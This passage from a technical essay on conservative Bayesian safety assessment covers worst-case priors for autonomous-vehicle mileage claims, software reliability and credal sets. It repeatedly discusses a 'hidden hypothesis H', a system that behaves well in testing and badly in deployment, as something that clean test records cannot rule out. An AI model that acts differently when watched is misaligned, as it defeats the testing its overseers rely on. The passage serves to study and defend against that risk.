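Suppose the assessor wants 95% confidence that the vehicle is at least as safe as a human driver. If no fatalities occur, the worst prior puts 0.9 of its mass at the goal and the other 0.1 just above the human rate, where a clean record is as probable as it can be for an unsafe vehicle. Reaching 95% confidence means raising the odds of safety from 9:1 to 19:1, which takes 69 million miles. With a prior confidence of 0.1, it takes 476 million. A widely cited RAND Corporation study, which used classical statistics and no prior, put the requirement at 275 million miles. By the same formula, the conservative method needs fewer miles than RAND's whenever the prior confidence is above about 0.49.

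The answer therefore depends heavily on the prior, and is only as good as the argument for the 0.9. Zhao and colleagues also point out that no amount of testing can support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, because the constraints allow every vehicle that meets the goal to only just meet it, and a conservative analysis cannot rule this out from fatality-free miles.

Fatalities change the picture. The following table gives the miles needed for 95% confidence, with a prior confidence of 0.9 in the conservative analysis:

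| Fatalities observed | Claimed limit per billion miles | Uniform prior | Conservative analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.9 | 275 million | 69 million |
| 1 | 4.12 | 1.15 billion | 3.88 billion |
| 43 | 8.72 | 6.40 billion | 78.9 billion |

After a fatality, the worst prior moves its 0.9 probability from the goal to the lowest permitted rate, one in 10¹⁵. A vehicle that safe would almost never have had the accident, so the accident is very strong evidence against the favorable part of the prior. The choice of lower limit therefore matters a great deal after a fatality, although it had no effect on the fatality-free result. Reducing the limit to one in 10²⁰ raises the requirement after one fatality from 3.9 to 6.7 billion miles. With no lower limit, a single fatality would make the claim permanently impossible to support.

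The paper's example of a vehicle moving to a new city comes closest to the hidden hypothesis H. Suppose the vehicle has driven 69 million fatality-free miles in one city, enough to support the claim there. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the vehicle, it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, the vehicle needs about 19 million more fatality-free miles in the second city, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million.

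Very large amounts of testing in the first city can increase the amount required in the second. The worst prior includes a vehicle that is nearly perfect in the first city and unsafe in the second, and each additional mile in the first city makes that combination more probable relative to the alternatives. With 80% confidence, miles in the first city alone cannot raise the confidence in the second above 0.78. As with H, the evidence has to come from a setting where the predictions of the two hypotheses differ.

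### How detailed the constraints should be

Later work has varied how much of the prior the assessor specifies. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, started with a uniform prior on the probability that software fails on a single demand. An assessor using this prior needs to see 4,602 demands without failure to claim a 99% chance that the next 46 succeed. The requirement rose to 46,861 when they kept only the uniform prior's probabilities for three intervals, with boundaries at 0.000001 and 0.0001, and allowed any distribution of probability within each interval.

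The worst prior in that class puts nearly all of its mass at a failure probability of about 0.00024, which is low enough that the tests don't rule it out but high enough to undermine the claim. Specifying more and narrower intervals would bring the answer back toward 4,602, but this would be justified only if the assessor had a reason to believe the uniform prior in such detail. The tenfold difference shows how much the original conclusion depended on the prior's shape, which nobody had justified.

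More detailed data can also expose a gap in the constraints. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that determines whether a vehicle should intervene, and that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the total failure rate is very low and sets a lower limit on that total, but says nothing about the rate of each kind of failure. If the log shows one failure without stating its kind, the assessor's confidence drops but can recover with further success.

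If the log shows that the failure was a needless intervention, the lower bound on the assessor's confidence drops to zero and stays there. Under the worst prior, every good monitor fails only by missing dangers, so a single needless intervention rules them all out. Setting a tiny lower limit for each kind of failure, such as 10⁻¹⁵, allows the bound to recover. The coarser log gave a more favorable answer only because it hid this possibility. The authors conclude that even a conservative analysis of such data can be dangerously optimistic.

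They also describe how to justify each constraint. The target comes from the safety requirements, the confidence in it from structured questioning of experts, and the lower limits from evidence about the error rates of comparable systems. If several values are defensible, the assessor should vary them and see whether the conclusion changes. This is more guidance than the world-model proposals offer, but it depends on experience with comparable systems, which is missing for a new kind of AI.

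A worst-case prior is also specific to one claim. Zhao and colleagues show that the least favorable prior for a confidence bound is not the least favorable for the expected accident rate, and that reusing it for the rate gives results that are too optimistic. A verifier that bounds several kinds of harm therefore needs a separate calculation for each.

### Credal sets in current machine learning

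Several recent papers compute with sets of distributions but take the sets as inputs. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026) presents programs that return the best and worst expected results over a credal set. In its example, a robot moves forward with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and those limits are given as part of the problem. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) studies agents that choose actions by their lowest expected value over a set of models. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) uses credal sets to analyze regulation and interprets a set as containing the true distribution. A good set should meet that condition, but an analyst still needs a way to check whether a given set does.

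Conformal calibration can set the size of the set for ordinary prediction errors, for which records exist. It does not help with H, because a system that behaves well in tests and badly in use breaks the exchangeability that the guarantee requires, and the calibration results would not reveal this before the harm occurred.

### Choosing the set before choosing its size

Readers cannot interpret a result if the analyst reports only "ε = 0.1". In the example of 1,000 runs, the same ε gives 0.005 for a high failure rate, while for the hidden hypothesis it gives 0.99 under one base prior and about 0.1 under another. The analyst first has to name the error that the set should cover, because the choice between contamination and a ratio bound depends on that error.

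Enlarging a class cannot make up for choosing the wrong form. Increasing the ratio bound from 10 to 1,000 raises the upper probability of a failure rate of at least 1% from 0.0004 to 0.04, which may be enough to reject a good system, but an omitted H still has probability zero.

The opposite mistake is to let the free mass go anywhere, because some hypothesis will then always fit the record perfectly and predict disaster. If regulators required a probability of harm below one in a million, no system could pass unless ε was also below one in a million, and no expert could defend so small a figure for everything a world model might omit. The analyst therefore has to state which hypotheses may receive the free mass and justify excluding the others. A hypothesis such as H can have its own explicit share of the prior mass, while a ratio bound or a restricted contamination class covers the ordinary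 uncertainty about failure rates.

Whatever the form, the analyst can work backward from the verdict, as in the clinical trials. Suppose the system passes only if the upper probability of the relevant danger is at most 0.01. After 1,000 failure-free runs, the verdict changes at these sizes:

| Danger | Set | Size at which the verdict changes |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of at least 1% | Ratio bound around the uniform prior | k = 236 |
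| Failure rate of at least 1% | Contamination limited to failure rates | ε = 0.19 |
| Hidden hypothesis H | Contamination of a base prior that expected a clean record | ε = 0.01 |
| Hidden hypothesis H | Contamination of the uniform prior | ε = 0.00001 |

The figures for the failure rate leave a comfortable margin, and further testing would widen it. The figure of 0.01 for H equals the pass mark, and even a million clean runs would not change it. For the system to pass, its developer must argue for a prior probability of H below 0.01 or find evidence that would look different if H were true.
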